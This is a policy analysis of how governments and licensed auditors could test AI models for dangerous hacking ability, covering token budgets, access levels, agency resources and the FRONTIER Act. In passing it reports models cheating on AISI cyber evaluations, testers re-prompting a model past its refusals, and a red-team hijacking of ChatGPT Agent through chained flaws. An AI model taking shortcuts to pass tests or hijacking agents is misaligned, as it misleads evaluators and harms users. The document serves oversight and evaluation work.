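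Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights and reports that the model can no longer write exploits. Officials would have to answer five questions:

1. Does the test cover the capability that worries the government?
2. Is the reference model a fair comparison?
3. Did the testers get the most out of the model?
4. Could an attacker afford more computing than the testers used?
5. Does the model add to what attackers can already do?

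NIST's draft guidance on automated tests recommends that evaluators first write down which capability they are measuring and how somebody will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*). The choice of capability matters a lot for hacking, because a model might fail at exploiting known browser flaws and still be good at finding new ones or at moving through a company's network.

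A reference model can mislead officials if the developer trained it differently. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version of the same model. A less scrupulous company could train the unfiltered version further on hacking, which would widen the gap between the two scores and make the filter look more effective. Officials would need both models' training records to notice this.

How much of a model's ability a test reveals depends on the tester's experience. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some reverse-engineering tasks, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried again until it complied. A novice might have recorded those refusals as inability. Testers can also overestimate a model. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may lack the skill the task was supposed to measure.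 Someone therefore has to read each step the model took, as well as check whether it finished the task.

The last question, about added risk, was central to the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5. Evaluators call this risk "uplift", and the US government has no settled method for measuring it. NIST has published a draft on the subject and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

If an agency answered each of the five questions correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Some mistakes would be too small to change the decision, but a single large one can reverse it.

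### How a small test budget leads to the wrong order

Testers usually stop a model after it has used a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much this limit affects the results. The institute estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rose to about 14 hours.

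A rule might forbid a company to publish the weights of any model that can reliably do eight hours of expert hacking work. An agency that stopped testing a model at 2.5 million tokens would measure two hours and approve the release, but with the larger budget it would measure 14 hours and refuse.

An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 50 million would cost about $23 and 2.5 million a little over $1. The agency would have approved the model because its testers did not spend another $22 on each attempt, and could not have taken the weights back once they were released.

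AISI therefore recommends measuring a model at several token budgets and checking whether its score is still rising at the largest. If it is, the score is only a minimum for what the model can do. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, but models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

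Good tests will get more expensive as models improve. AISI finds that a model uses millions of tokens on work that takes an expert an hour, and billions on work that takes a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, one attempt at a week-long task would cost $2,300 if it used a billion tokens. Running 96 such tasks five times each, as AISI already does with shorter tasks, would cost about $1.1 million per model.

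If testers can spend without limit, an agency might mistakenly ban a model for an ability that no attacker could afford to use. Before anyone runs the test, officials therefore have to decide which attacker the rule is meant to stop.

### What each level of access allows

A tester's access to the model determines which of the five questions the tester can answer. Each level in this table includes the access above it:

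| What the tester has | What the tester can find out | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions only, with safeguards on | What an ordinary user can get from the model | Whether a refusal hides the capability |
| Questions, with safeguards off | What the model can do at release, compared with its rivals | What it can do after further training |
| A fine-tuning service run by the developer | Whether ordinary fine-tuning restores the capability | Whether other kinds of tampering would cost less |
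| Full weights | The recovery cost under every method the tester knows | Whether the reference model is fair |
| Training data, logs and earlier checkpoints | Whether the reference model is fair and the filter worked as described | What the developer kept off the record |

A government can write a good definition without access to any model, so it can do this before any company submits one. If a developer hosts its model and doesn't sell fine-tuning, tests with safeguards off may be enough to judge what outsiders could do with the service. A company that wants to publish a model's weights should have to give them to the tester first.

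American testers evaluate models mostly by asking them questions. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 under which CAISI receives models with few or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024. The administration did not disclose the details, so the public cannot tell whether CAISI may also fine-tune the models.

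The clearest evidence that questions alone can mislead is gpt-oss-120b's score of zero on biological threat questions, which came from its refusals.

Limited access can also leave testers with too few results. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. K3 never reached the final stage of an exploit in those tasks. But a model that succeeds 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing all 41 (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05), so the result cannot rule out a success rate of several percent, which would be useful to someone with hundreds of flaws to try.

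### Mistakes by experienced testers

Even good testers make mistakes. In July 2025 CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. They found two security flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them, because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. Officials who demanded a verdict at that point would have heard that the flaws were harmless. After more analysis, the staff combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

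Time and a team with mixed expertise both helped correct the mistake. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and the weaknesses of AI agents. In June 2026, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, based on a finding that had reached officials the night before.

Predictions of what AI models can do can err in either direction. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

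Some features of the test made the models look more dangerous than they would be against a real company. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, Help Net Security reports. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. But AISI treats the results as a minimum. The testers did not try a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide, any of which might have helped the models do better.

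Since GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, the test is good evidence that the newer models are much better at hacking. It is weaker evidence of how often they would break into a well-defended company, and Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably do so. The test would support an order that restricted the models because they are much stronger than their predecessors, but not one that assumed a particular rate of successful attacks.

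AISI handled the uncertainty in its study of open-weight models well. It warned that it had probably underestimated them slightly. It also repeated the comparison with 20 times as many tokens and a larger set of tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed one. A regulator can therefore see which way the error probably runs and one reason to think it is small. Officials should expect any report on a removed capability to provide the same information about its own error.

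### The public agencies

Three public bodies already test leading models or have the power to demand tests, and none has plentiful staff, money and legal power together.

| Agency | Staff | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it order a limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (United States) | Less than a third of AISI's in July 2026 | No | No, though the commerce secretary can |
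| AISI (United Kingdom) | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | No | No |
| AI Office (European Union) | More than 125, with 71 in the two units that supervise models | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, through the European Commission |

CAISI got its new name in the autumn. According to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models for hidden backdoors.

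Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A $10 million loan spread over two years brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. In June, NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) set out a plan to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the next fiscal year. A House bill would provide $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

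A recovery test that searches for the cheapest attack on one very large model would cost $7.5 million by the earlier estimate, which is three quarters of the center's annual appropriation. Finishing the search in a month would take about 3,500 chips.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better placed to do it. It has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and developers give it their models before release. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. But AISI depends on the developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

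The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers and has been able to use them since August 2, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says the office's staff includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that only 40 people there worked on AI safety. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in the two supervising units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the two units to about 111 people. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

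Expertise is of little use if decision-makers ignore it. Kessler told Congress that CAISI had evaluated the risk before the June order. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Both accounts can be true, since officials may commission a test and then decide on other grounds. A law could prevent this by making CAISI's written findings a condition of any order.

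The center has also lost some of its independence. In April the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the center has had no permanent head since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this closeness to the president could bring the center more money and prominence, but critics fear officials could soften its findings to suit the industry.

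Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The ban was not complete, since the joint study of Kimi K3 appeared in July, but in August Congress was asking why the center's reports on AI systems had stopped. If an agency publishes nothing, outsiders cannot find mistakes like the one CAISI found in its own work on ChatGPT Agent.

### Licensed private evaluators

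Private companies could supply some of the people regulators lack. Two American proposals from Obernolte and Trahan, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to audit AI developers. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, compares this arrangement with direct testing by CAISI.

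The obvious weakness is that the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Sexton warns that auditors could become rubber stamps, since an auditor that fails a model risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor. The developer has even more power over its auditor when no law requires the audit. Amodei and Altman both promote outside evaluation, and Anthropic's draft bill would guarantee evaluators routine access, but for now the companies can restrict what evaluators see or stop using them. A regulator could reduce this dependence by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee that every large developer owes, regardless of the audit's result.

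Sexton thinks private auditors would be better protected from political interference. A president who disliked a company could pressure a government tester more easily than several private ones. But under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary then decides whether to suspend or restrict the model, so the political decision would remain with the government, as it was in June.

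The need for secrecy is a reason to have governments do the testing. Government testers can use intelligence about what foreign attackers are trying to do, while private auditors would find it harder to get classified information. Governments can also include dangerous biological details in a test without handing them to a private company. Using private auditors would mean more companies holding test questions and unreleased weights, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

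Private auditors may be faster than government. Sexton points out that developers release models every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to approve a product. Government AI testers have so far been much quicker than the FDA. CAISI and AISI published their first results on Kimi K3 seven days after its launch, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after its limited release began. But K3's testers ran only a selection of tests. A single attempt to undo DETER on a very large model could take 18 days on 16 chips, so a good recovery test would take more time or much more hardware, whether government or a private auditor ran it.

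### Standards for the people who test

A government needs to decide what counts as a competent audit before it licenses auditors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary and covers automated tests, which are less suited to cases where a person works with the model, such as a novice getting help with a pathogen.

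A certificate could at least state the audit's level of access, its largest budget, the kinds of tampering tried and the reference model. Regulators could then distinguish "no recovery after $1 million of fine-tuning with full weights" from the weaker claim "no harmful answers through the public website", though a developer might advertise both as independent verification. They could accept the weaker certificate for a hosted model and require the stronger one before a company publishes weights.

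The article on CAISI's May agreements opposes all government-imposed tests. It favours a standard set of benchmarks but would leave the market to develop them, because compulsory testing could slow American developers and help large companies shut out open-source competitors. The worry about cost is reasonable, since a $7.5 million search would be trivial for Anthropic and ruinous for a start-up, but public funding for the tests would ease that problem. Tests developed by the market would still depend on payment from developers, who are the main customers for tests of their own models and would have reason to prefer the ones they pass.

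Sexton's sharpest criticism is that neither proposal requires anyone, inside or outside government, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. The auditors would check the developer's procedures and report emergencies. Under the Great American AI Act as drafted, developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.
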